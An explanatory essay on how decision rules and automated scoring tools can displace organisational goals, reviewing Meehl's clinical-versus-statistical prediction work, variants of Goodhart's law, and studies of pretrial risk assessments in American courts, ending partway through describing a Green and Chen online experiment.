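# How rule-based and automated decision systems change what organisations pursue

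## Rules, human judgement and the gap between a measure and a goal

Courts, welfare agencies, hospitals and armed forces make large numbers of decisions about people, such as who waits for trial in jail, whose tax return gets a second look, which patient receives a donated kidney and which building an aircraft strikes. For about a century officials have passed parts of this work to written procedures, and in recent decades to software. A decision rule is a written procedure that turns stated facts about a case into a decision or recommendation, whether a person or a computer applies it. For example, a parole board follows a decision rule when it adds up points on a sheet of paper. An automated decision system is software that applies a decision rule or a statistical model and issues a decision, score or recommendation, such as the program a benefits agency uses to work out each claimant's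 entitlement.

Organisations usually adopt rule-based and automated decision systems to do their existing work more accurately and with less favouritism. But a rule can use only what somebody has written down or measured, which is seldom everything the organisation cares about. An organisation that replaces judgement with a rule may therefore pursue its old goal better, or it may start pursuing a different one. Psychologists have mostly studied whether rules predict more accurately than people do, while sociologists and economists have mostly studied how rules and measures distort the work around them. These are different questions, so the answers don't contradict each other, although they appear to.

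### A college that admits by predicted grades

The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* uses college admissions as an example. Suppose a college states in its prospectus that it wants students who will do well academically and add something to campus life. This is its stated goal, the aim set out for an organisation in a law, mandate, order or, as here, a prospectus. Nobody can measure this in a school-leaver, so the college fits a statistical model to past students' records, predicts the grade average each applicant would earn at college, and admits the applicants with the highest predictions. The grade average is the model's target variable, the quantity its builders chose to predict. It is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

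Grades depend partly on which courses a student picks, so the model favours applicants who will choose easy ones. If the college keeps admitting these applicants, its goal in practice (what its decisions favour overall) is high grades regardless of how students get them, even if it states a different goal in its prospectus.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an organisation has picked a bad proxy or has a goal it would rather not state. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that software for choosing patients for an extra-care programme used predicted future cost as a stand-in for medical need. It therefore underrated the needs of Black patients, on whom the health system spent less at the same level of illness. This is usually read as the developers' mistake about the proxy, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that the health system may have wanted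 to cut costs, in which case the target variable fitted its real goal well. Stated goals can also be muddled from the start. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) gives the example of a committee whose members want incompatible things. No single measure can track all their aims, so they tacitly settle the dispute when they adopt one.

Some automated systems have no target variable. They only apply rules that legislators or managers wrote by hand, or they imitate the past decisions of human staff, as essay-marking programs imitate teachers. In a hand-written rule, the proxies are in the eligibility conditions, where they are easy to overlook.

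### The evidence that rules predict better

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many pointed towards success. Prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. The excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* include the hit rates for two of them. Their forecasts of success were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Burgess's count, but their forecasts of failure were right only 30 and 51 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent. The psychiatrists had also set aside an unknown number of doubtful cases, while Burgess's count covered everyone.

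The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected this and similar comparisons in a 1954 book. He used "clinical prediction" for a forecast that a trained person makes in their head, and "statistical prediction" for one that comes from a formula or table. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the exception's statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie. Meehl was more careful in 1954 than many who later cited him. He noted that the studies gave little information about how skilled the clinicians were, and that nearly all of them concerned just three outcomes: success in training, reoffending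 and recovery from severe mental illness.

Four decades later, the evidence had grown to 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. Grove and Meehl counted one method as better only if the gap mattered in practice, roughly the difference between being right 50 per cent and 60 per cent of the time. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies and clinicians in 8, with 64 ties. Grove and Meehl wrote as advocates and accused many clinicians of unethical practice. But the main bias in the data favoured the clinicians, who in most studies had all the information the formula had and more. The formula never had more information than the clinician. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The judges' experience did not change the pattern, but clinicians did relatively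 worse when the evidence included an interview.

The formulas' main advantage over experienced people is consistency. People are good at noticing relevant facts but poor at combining them the same way each time. Meehl's book describes skilled case readers who rated features of an interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the eventual outcome in a new sample of 47 cases, while the same readers' overall forecasts had no validity.

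*Determinants of linear judgment* sets out what psychologists call the lens model equation. If a judge has no useful knowledge beyond the facts in the formula, the judge's accuracy (the correlation between judgement and outcome) is the product of three numbers: how closely the judge's implicit weights match the best ones, how predictable the outcome is from the facts, and how consistently the judge applies the weights. If these are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, accuracy is about 0.50. If a clerk applies the judge's own weights without variation, consistency rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.63, though nobody has learned anything new about the cases. To do better than the clerk, the judge would need extra hunches that correlate at about 0.3 with whatever the formula misses, which is possible but difficult.

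In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) compared expert judgements with formulas that applied the same randomly chosen weights to every candidate, using three sets of hiring data covering 847 people. The random formulas reliably did better. This probably works only where each fact in the formula counts in the right direction, which means that somebody has already used their knowledge to choose the facts. Properly fitted weights should do better still, and Dawes had already concluded in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that such weights outperform clinical intuition.

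A further advantage of rules, unrelated to accuracy, is that anyone who wants to fit a model must first say what it should predict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses work on American housing assistance by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that housing authorities rank veterans above households heavily burdened by rent and rarely explain why. An explicit target variable would have forced people to debate that ranking openly.

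All this creates a strong presumption against the override, meaning a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. In one of Meehl's studies, counsellors who already knew the formula's forecast of a student's grades tended to make worse forecasts than the formula, although the difference was of borderline statistical significance. An organisation that trusts this literature will discourage its staff from overriding the tool. It then faces the problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and some outputs badly need checking. In one American state, an assessor filling in a computer form that would decide whether a disabled person received a paid carer recorded no foot problems because the person had no feet.

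The comparisons, however many there are, measure how well two methods forecast the same outcome. They cannot establish that it was the right outcome to forecast. The university counsellors and the equations in Meehl's book, for example, were both predicting first-year marks. Burgess also worked from old files. No prisoner had known which 21 facts would count, and no warden's budget had depended on the tally, but both of these things change once a rule is in force.

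### How a measure takes the place of a goal

In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", the sociologist Robert Merton described what he called the displacement of goals, in which people adopt a rule or measure to serve a goal and then come to pursue the rule or measure for its own sake. A large organisation needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains and rewards them for keeping to the rules. Over time, the staff stop asking what purpose the rules serve, and they apply them even in unforeseen cases where doing so defeats that purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Richard Byrd's Antarctic expedition. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because he had not lived continuously in the United States for five years, even though he had been away in Antarctica with the Americans.

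Merton's officials were not cheating and gained little from their rigidity, but later writers added pressure and self-interest to the explanation. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later supplied the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Most later writers use Goodhart's law to mean that a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people act to improve the measure. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who according to Manheim seems to have had the idea before Goodhart, argued that the more weight an indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. The second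 effect is more serious because the damage reaches the work as well as the statistics.

The behaviour Campbell had in mind is now called gaming, which means changing behaviour or records to get a better score without serving the goal behind it. American units in Vietnam did this when they padded their body counts. A person who games a measure knows that the score is not the goal. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied people who lose sight of that difference. In 2012 they coined the word surrogation for managers' habit of treating a measure as if it were the thing measured, for example treating a customer survey score as customer satisfaction itself. Pay that depended on the measure strengthened the habit, but the habit persisted after the researchers removed that pay, and even when chasing the measure cost the managers money. It weakened when pay depended on several measures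 instead of one. In later work by Paul Black and colleagues, telling managers that somebody was measuring a quantity was enough to trigger surrogation.

This distinction matters when repairing an organisation, because auditors can catch people who game a measure but are less likely to catch people who sincerely believe it captures the goal. Those people may well have designed the audit, and they have nothing to hide.

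### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four of the failures that the term "Goodhart's law" covers. In their set-up, an official cannot observe the goal, so the official selects cases that score above a threshold on some measure.

The variant of Goodhart's law called regressional can occur without any misbehaviour. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who picks the highest scores also tends to pick cases where noise raised the score. Height is correlated with skill at basketball, for example, but the tallest players are unlikely to be the best. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and equal variance, noise accounts for half of the variation in scores and, on average, half of any high score. A case that scores 3 above average is then expected to be only 1.5 above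 average on the goal. If the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance, the expected value is 2.4.

That discount does not change the ranking as long as the noise is equally large for everyone. Often it is not, because some people have thick files and others thin ones. For example, a person with a thin file might score 3, where the noise and the goal have equal variance, while a person with a thick file scores 2.5, where the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance. Their expected values on the goal are 1.5 and 2.0, so a rule that ranks by score alone puts them in the wrong order. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure, though a better measure will shrink it.

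Extremal failure happens when a measure is used outside the range in which it worked. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit is a fair guide to wind damage on most days but not in a hurricane. Selecting the most extreme scores means relying on the measure where nobody has checked that it still tracks the goal.

In the causal variant, the official's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal, even if that link was real and everyone had understood it correctly. For example, if a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking technique, their marks on two different tests may both go up, and a mark on one test then carries less information about the mark on the other.

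Adversarial failure involves other people who have their own aims. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that adversaries can work through any of the other mechanisms, by exploiting noise, pushing cases into extreme regions or tampering with causes. Adversaries can do this even without a reward from the official, if they know which measure the official will use and can arrange matters in advance.

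### Paying for one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related result with a model, published in 1991, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their main finding is that rewarding the measured task makes the worker try harder but also draws effort away from whatever the employer cannot measure.

In a simple model, a caseworker divides the week between closing files, which the office counts, and checking facts, which it does not. A decision is worth something only if the caseworker does both, so the value of a week's work is the hours spent closing multiplied by the hours spent checking. On a flat salary, the caseworker is willing to work 40 hours and does not much mind how they are divided, so the manager asks for 20 hours of each, and the week's work is worth 400. If the office adds a bonus for each closed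 file, the caseworker works 45 hours and spends them all on closing, because an hour of checking takes as much effort and earns no bonus. The office then records its highest ever count of closed files, but the week's work is worth zero because no facts were checked.

Real people keep some conscience about the unpaid task, so their effort on it will rarely fall so completely. But it can still fall without anyone being dishonest or confused, so a measure can divert an organisation from its goals without Campbell's corruption or surrogation. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat wage can be the best contract when an essential part of the job is hard to measure, even if the rest is easy to count. Employers who find that unsatisfying can turn to the literature on designing measures that are harder to game.

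### When pursuing the measure does harm

Most of these mechanisms don't establish how much harm a measure does once it stops working. It may only waste effort, or it may lead the organisation to choose worse cases than it would have chosen if it had pursued high scores less hard. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the first outcome weak and the second strong, and proves which to expect under stated conditions. It uses the same equation as before, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error independent of the goal, and examines whether a higher score still goes with a higher value on the goal among the top-scoring cases.

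Whether stricter selection on a measure keeps serving the goal depends on how common very large errors are. If goal and error both follow normal distributions, the correlation among the top cases falls towards zero extremely slowly, and stricter selection keeps helping a little. Under a power law, huge values are rare but far more common than under a normal curve. If goal and error both follow power laws, pursuing the measure becomes harmful when the error has the thicker tail, meaning that enormous errors are more common than enormous true values. The correlation among the highest scores then turns negative. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure remains an excellent guide at the top.

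An example shows why the sign flips. Say the threshold is a score of 100, and the errors follow a power law in which errors above a given size average a third more than that size. A case with a true value of 40 needs an error of at least 60 to pass. Such errors average 80, so the average passing score is 120. A case with a true value of 10 needs an error of at least 90. Those errors average 120, so the average passing score is 130. Among the cases that pass, the worse one therefore tends to score higher. The same pattern appears when someone sorts a spreadsheet of expense claims to find fraud and sees misplaced decimal points at the very top.

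El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate roughly how selective an organisation can be before a measure becomes unsafe to use. When the goal has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a measure that correlates at 0.9 with the goal is safe for selecting about the top half of cases, but not a smaller share. At 0.99, it is safe down to about the top 14 per cent. When the goal also follows a power law, problems arise only at far stricter selection, so these figures are not a general rule. They do suggest that an agency acting on the top half of its list can rely on the measure more safely than one acting on the top hundredth.

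The theorem's weak point is its assumption that error and goal are independent. The two researchers concede that this assumption probably fails once a system changes the world it measures, and they show that the harm can then grow without limit. They also ran a small simulation of a program that recommends content to a user and underestimates how far the user's tastes will drift towards whatever it shows. Across 100,000 settings of the program, measure and goal were strongly correlated, at 0.8. Yet the setting that scored best on the measure reached only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score any setting reached was 56,539.

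### What to ask of each case

Whether a particular tool has improved an organisation's aim or changed it is a question of fact, and the theory cannot settle it in advance. The same questions apply to a bail court's risk score and to an army's target list:

- What was the stated goal, who set it, and was it clear enough for anyone to tell success from failure?
- What did the tool measure or predict, and where did that quantity part company with the goal?
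- Who changed their behaviour once the tool was in use? It may have been the staff, by deferring to it or overriding it, or their managers, or the people on the receiving end, who can learn what raises a score.
- What happened to outcomes, in terms of the goal itself and not the measure, and compared with what people would have decided without the tool?

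## Pretrial risk scores in American courts

When police in the United States arrest someone, a judge must decide where that person, who has not been convicted, waits for the case to end. The judge can release them on a promise to come back, add conditions such as drug testing or regular check-ins, or require cash bail, which is money held as security. Some places also let judges order detention outright. A defendant who cannot pay bail stays in jail, so a high enough sum has the same effect as a detention order.

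Judges' legal aims conflict in pretrial decisions. Courts are supposed to jail as few unconvicted people as possible, but they also want defendants to turn up for trial and commit no crimes in the meantime. States differ on which risks judges should consider. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, cite Arizona and Iowa, where judges weigh the risks of both a missed court date and a new crime, and New York, where the law focused on missed court dates alone. Even with a complete list of risks, a judge still has to decide how many unnecessary weeks in jail are justified to prevent one burglary.

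Judges also work fast. In the large mid-Atlantic city studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), bail hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges usually made up their minds beforehand from a written report. In Meehl's comparisons, formulas mostly matched or beat experts at this kind of repeated forecast from a file, and many courts now give judges a risk score. Researchers have asked whether the scores predict better than judges do, whether judges follow them, and whether release, rearrest and fairness improve as a result, but a good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

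### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent tool of this kind. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a trial from 2017 to 2019, court staff looked up nine facts about each defendant's criminal history, mostly past convictions and missed court dates, and added the defendant's age. The PSA did not use race or gender. It applied fixed weights, which its designers had calculated from past cases, to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a violent crime.

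A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, turned the three results into a recommendation. It recommended a signature bond, a signed promise to return with no money down, if both scores were 4 or lower and there was no violence flag. It recommended a large cash bond, of $1,000 or more, if there was a flag or if either score was 6. It recommended a small cash bond for everyone else. For a defendant with two 4s and no flag, one more point on either score would therefore have changed the recommendation from a signature bond to a small cash bond.

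A statistical model can estimate how likely misconduct is, but somebody has to decide how much risk justifies bail, so no model can establish that the line belongs between 4 and 5. According to *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the framework takes account of a county's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, neither of which is a fact about the defendant. Angelova and colleagues define the cut-off in their model as the designer's preference for release.

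The same predicted risk can justify either detention or release, depending on how the two possible errors are weighed. Suppose that detention prevents all misconduct, and that detaining someone needlessly is *c* times as bad as releasing someone who then offends. If the chance of an offence is *p*, and the harm of an offence counts as 1, the expected harm is *p* from release and *c*(1 − *p*) from detention. Detention does less harm only if *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, 20 per cent if a needless detention is a quarter as bad, and 75 per cent if it is three times as bad. A defendant with a 30 per cent risk would be detained under the 20 per cent threshold and released under the other two.

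The cut-off can also leave out one of the law's aims. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to minimise both missed court dates and new arrests, and the local tool had a score for each. But the tool recommended detention only for people with the top score for new crime. The score for missed court dates affected only the suggested conditions of release. Officials can also change the policy for turning scores into recommendations without changing the predictions, as happened when the software used in American immigration detention stopped recommending release.

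### What a rule could do in New York

Court records show whether released defendants returned to court and whether police arrested them again, but nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. These missing outcomes make it hard to compare a model with judges. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judges' own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Researchers cannot simply ignore the detained defendants, since they are the ones whom judges thought most dangerous.

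We can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and this gap in the data is large enough to undermine most conclusions. Angelova and colleagues tested the two extreme assumptions, that none of the detained defendants would have offended and that all of them would have. Across that range, the share of judges who performed worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

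Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tackled the problem with records of several hundred thousand New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict misconduct. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers used this to compare the model with the judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and uses the model to pick the 10 riskiest to jail. Each method then releases 80 defendants. If the model's 80 commit fewer offences than the strict judge's, the model's selection of whom to jail was better.

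This comparison works only for a rule that jails more people than the lenient judges did. To simulate releasing someone whom judges jailed, a researcher has to estimate how that person would have behaved, for instance from released defendants with similar records. The estimate will be too optimistic if judges had noticed warning signs missing from the records. Kleinberg and colleagues used several methods to deal with this problem and still found large possible gains. In one simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime, but a city could not have both gains in full.

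"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" also considers the objection that judges may pursue aims the model ignores, such as preventing violence in particular or avoiding racial inequity. In its simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. The reduction in disparities depends on the model and how its users set it up. Later estimates from New York suggest that a sophisticated model can discriminate against Black defendants even when its training data doesn't include race.

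Other work on the same city supports the finding that judges mispredict, though its estimates are more modest. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes about defendants' risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) point to people's general difficulty with probabilities, which long experience on the bench does not remove. A court may not need an elaborate model to predict better than judges do. In the mid-Atlantic city, a simple points score predicted misconduct about as well as a model like the one Kleinberg and colleagues built.

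But the New York figures measure what is possible if a model decides every case and nobody overrides it, which no American court of the period was proposing. They don't show how judges respond to a score, and evidence on that was already emerging from Kentucky.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. In 2011 a state law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider the score in every bail decision, although they could still depart from it. According to the points table in force from March 2011 to July 2013, reproduced in an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, defendants with 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The state then switched to the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

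In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases and found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial. Even that increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only four, from 63 to 67 per cent.

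Release without money bail rose more than overall release, by 13 percentage points compared with 4, but the increase soon wore off (The Intercept, 2020). Many of the people whom judges now excused from paying would probably have paid and been released anyway, which would explain the difference. Even at its peak, release without money bail was far less common than the tool advised. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports that the tool recommended immediate release without money for 90 per cent of defendants, and judges granted it to about 35 per cent.

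Kentucky also did not see the improvement without trade-offs that the New York simulations had predicted. In a post on Stevenson's work, the American Judges Association (2017) noted that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases, as one would expect if judges released somewhat more people without getting better at choosing them. Stevenson also found no effect on racial disparities. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* mentions a 2019 study in which judges more readily ignored release recommendations for Black defendants at moderate risk. If this second-hand account is right, the people who had most to gain lost part of any benefit.

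Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows that judges in Kentucky did respond to the tool, at least in cases near the cut-off. They could already see the risk scores before the law took effect. In 2011, low and moderate scores began to come with a recommendation of lenient bail, meaning release without money, while high scores still came without one. Albright compared how bail changed on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high scores. Among marginal cases, the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.

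The judges already had the predictions, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. In Albright's account, it reduced the blame a judge could face for a lenient decision. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge who followed the official recommendation has some protection. The same reasoning suggests that a recommendation to detain would make release riskier for a judge's reputation, so whoever sets the cut-off can influence judges in both directions. Albright's figure is compatible with Stevenson's small overall effect because it is a relative increase in one kind of bail decision among defendants near the cut-off, many of whom would have left jail under the old terms too.

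Judges elsewhere also treat the recommendation as optional. *Judging Risk* quotes a federal judge's finding that local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) records what judges said when asked to think aloud as they decided cases with the PSA. They looked first at the seriousness of the charge and the violence flag. One had "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" and preferred to read the individual risk factors. Another deferred to the tool for defendants at the top or bottom of the scale but went back to the details for anyone with a 3, 4 or 5. One judge was uneasy that a defendant with no record had scored 2 for new crime, probably because young people are more likely to be rearrested.

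### When judges overrule the tool

An override is not necessarily a mistake, because the judge may have information that the tool lacks or may want to release more people than the tool's designers did. Angelova and colleagues separated these two reasons by comparing each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 85 of every 100 defendants, they compare the judge's misconduct rate with the rate that would have resulted from releasing the 85 with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the designers but ranks defendants in the same order as the tool will have the same misconduct rate, so any difference comes from the ranking.

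The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted use of the tool. Judges overrode the tool's recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. They still paid attention to the recommendations, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

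The researchers estimated the missing outcomes using the near-random assignment of judges. For each possible cut-off, some judges released almost everyone whose score fell below it. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct rates among these judges' defendants to a release rate of 100 per cent, to estimate what would happen if the court released the whole group. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the observed release rates, but several ways of fitting it produced similar estimates.

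Judges' overrides of the tool raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which is about 24 more people missing court or being arrested again for every 1,000 released. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random choices. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 has the same main results.

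The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but differed in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. The weaker judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

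The estimates for individual judges are too noisy for a court to reliably identify the good ones and let only them override the risk scores. The results hold separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, so they probably don't arise from judges caring about one of these more than the others. The study also assumes that judges should pursue only what the law in that city allows, which is to minimise misconduct while releasing most people. It therefore does not establish that overrides would be equally poor in a state where judges may lawfully consider more.

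### A randomised trial in Dane County

Imai and colleagues randomly assigned the tool itself in Dane County, which none of the studies above did. They believe theirs was the first randomised trial of a modern risk score's effect on judges. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the PSA and its recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record.

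The first analysis, in 2020, covered 1,891 defendants who entered the trial in its first year, with two years of follow-up. The percentages below come from the counts that Imai and colleagues published.

| | Judge without PSA (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bond under $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bond of $1,000 or more | 11.2% | 11.9% |
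| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Imai and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) had little effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It also had no substantial effect on existing racial bias in the judge's decisions. They found tentative signs that the PSA led the judge to treat women more leniently and men with high scores more strictly, which would widen the gap between the sexes.

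The PSA could have improved choices about individuals even if the totals stayed similar, so Ben-Michael and colleagues returned to the data to check. Random assignment let them compare errors without knowing how the people on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, because each group should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on one. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people when shown the PSA, fewer of them must be getting cash bail. In the 2020 counts, 52.4 per cent of defendants without the PSA received a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 53.1 per cent of those with it. The 0.7-point gap is well within what chance would produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes.

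When the judge could see the tool's recommendation, the judge's agreement with it rose from about 70 to 75.5 per cent, but the judge's decisions became no more accurate.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had been final, though they could calculate only a range of possible results because no defendant in the trial was treated this way. Within that range, the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, especially on non-white defendants. The judge's decisions are clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. The tool was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, also made harsher decisions than the judge when the researchers gave it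 the same facts.

This appears to contradict the New York and mid-Atlantic studies, in which the tool or model beat most judges, but much of the conflict may come from the cut-offs. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested only how well the tool ranked defendants. The Dane County comparison used the tool's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 per cent. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too often if its cut-off is too low. Imai and colleagues had already concluded that the recommendations were too severe unless a new crime was considerably worse than an unnecessary incarceration. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, a 2021 paper, used the trial's data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules.

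These results come from roughly 40 per cent of the cases enrolled in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. They also cover only one county's judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) addresses this limit by replacing the Dane County decisions with those of simulated judges who respond more or less strongly to the score. A tool's measured effect depends partly on the people using it, and a score may change how much weight they give to risk, a possibility researchers have tested in the laboratory.

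*Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first release decision from electronic files, without a live hearing, so the researchers could see everything the judge saw, which removes one source of uncertainty. The trial also randomly assigned people instead of cases, so a defendant whose judge received the PSA after one arrest stayed in that group after any later arrest.

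### Release without a judge

*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* describes how Kentucky began in 2017 to use the risk assessment to release low-risk defendants without a judge's involvement. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. The programme cut the total hours that arrested people spent in detention by 43 per cent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

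The programme reduced jailing far more than the 2011 law had, because judges could not return to their old habits. But more people failed to appear in court, whereas in the New York simulations the improvement had no downside. Automatic release also makes the eligibility rule matter much more, because a badly placed cut-off determines who is released, while under the 2011 law it was only poor advice that judges could ignore.

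## An experiment on whether risk scores make people care more about risk

Court records show what a judge decided, but not how risky the judge thought the defendant was. When a judge sees a high score and orders detention, the score may have raised the judge's estimate of the risk, or it may have led the judge to give the same estimated risk more weight against the defendant's liberty. The difference matters because a better estimate helps a court pursue the aims it already has, while giving risk more weight changes those aims in practice without any vote by a legislature.

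*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, explains why court data can't easily separate these effects. Judges also care about goals such as deterrence and just punishment, so researchers can't infer a judge's risk estimate from a decision. Green and Chen (2021) tried to avoid this problem by running an online experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

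### Two decisions and four groups

Some participants played a judge deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. Others played a government official deciding whether to approve or reject applications for home improvement loans. The United States government offers such loans to people on low incomes who cannot get affordable ones from a bank, so an official who rejected every risky applicant would defeat the programme's purpose. Green and Chen knew of no government that used risk scores for these loans, though lenders commonly use such scores.

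They built one tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants released before trial, to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. They built the other from the records of 45,218 home improvement loans from the lending company Lending Club, to predict default. Given one defendant who missed court or was rearrested and one who did neither, the court tool gave the first a higher risk score about 67 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the loan tool was 69 per cent. *Man and machine* reports that pretrial tools in use score between 64 and 73 per cent on this measure, so the court tool's accuracy was ordinary.

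In May 2020, Green and Chen recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept the 2,140 who finished and passed the comprehension and attention checks, 1,040 in the court setting and 1,100 in the loan setting. Each participant read short profiles containing seven facts, such as a defendant's age, charge and earlier arrests. About half also saw the tool's prediction, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. The tool never recommended a decision, and Green and Chen told participants they could use its predictions however they liked.

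In each setting, about three-quarters of participants made yes-or-no decisions about 30 people. The rest estimated the risk for 40 people and made no decisions. Everyone received $3, and the estimators could earn up to $1 more for accuracy.

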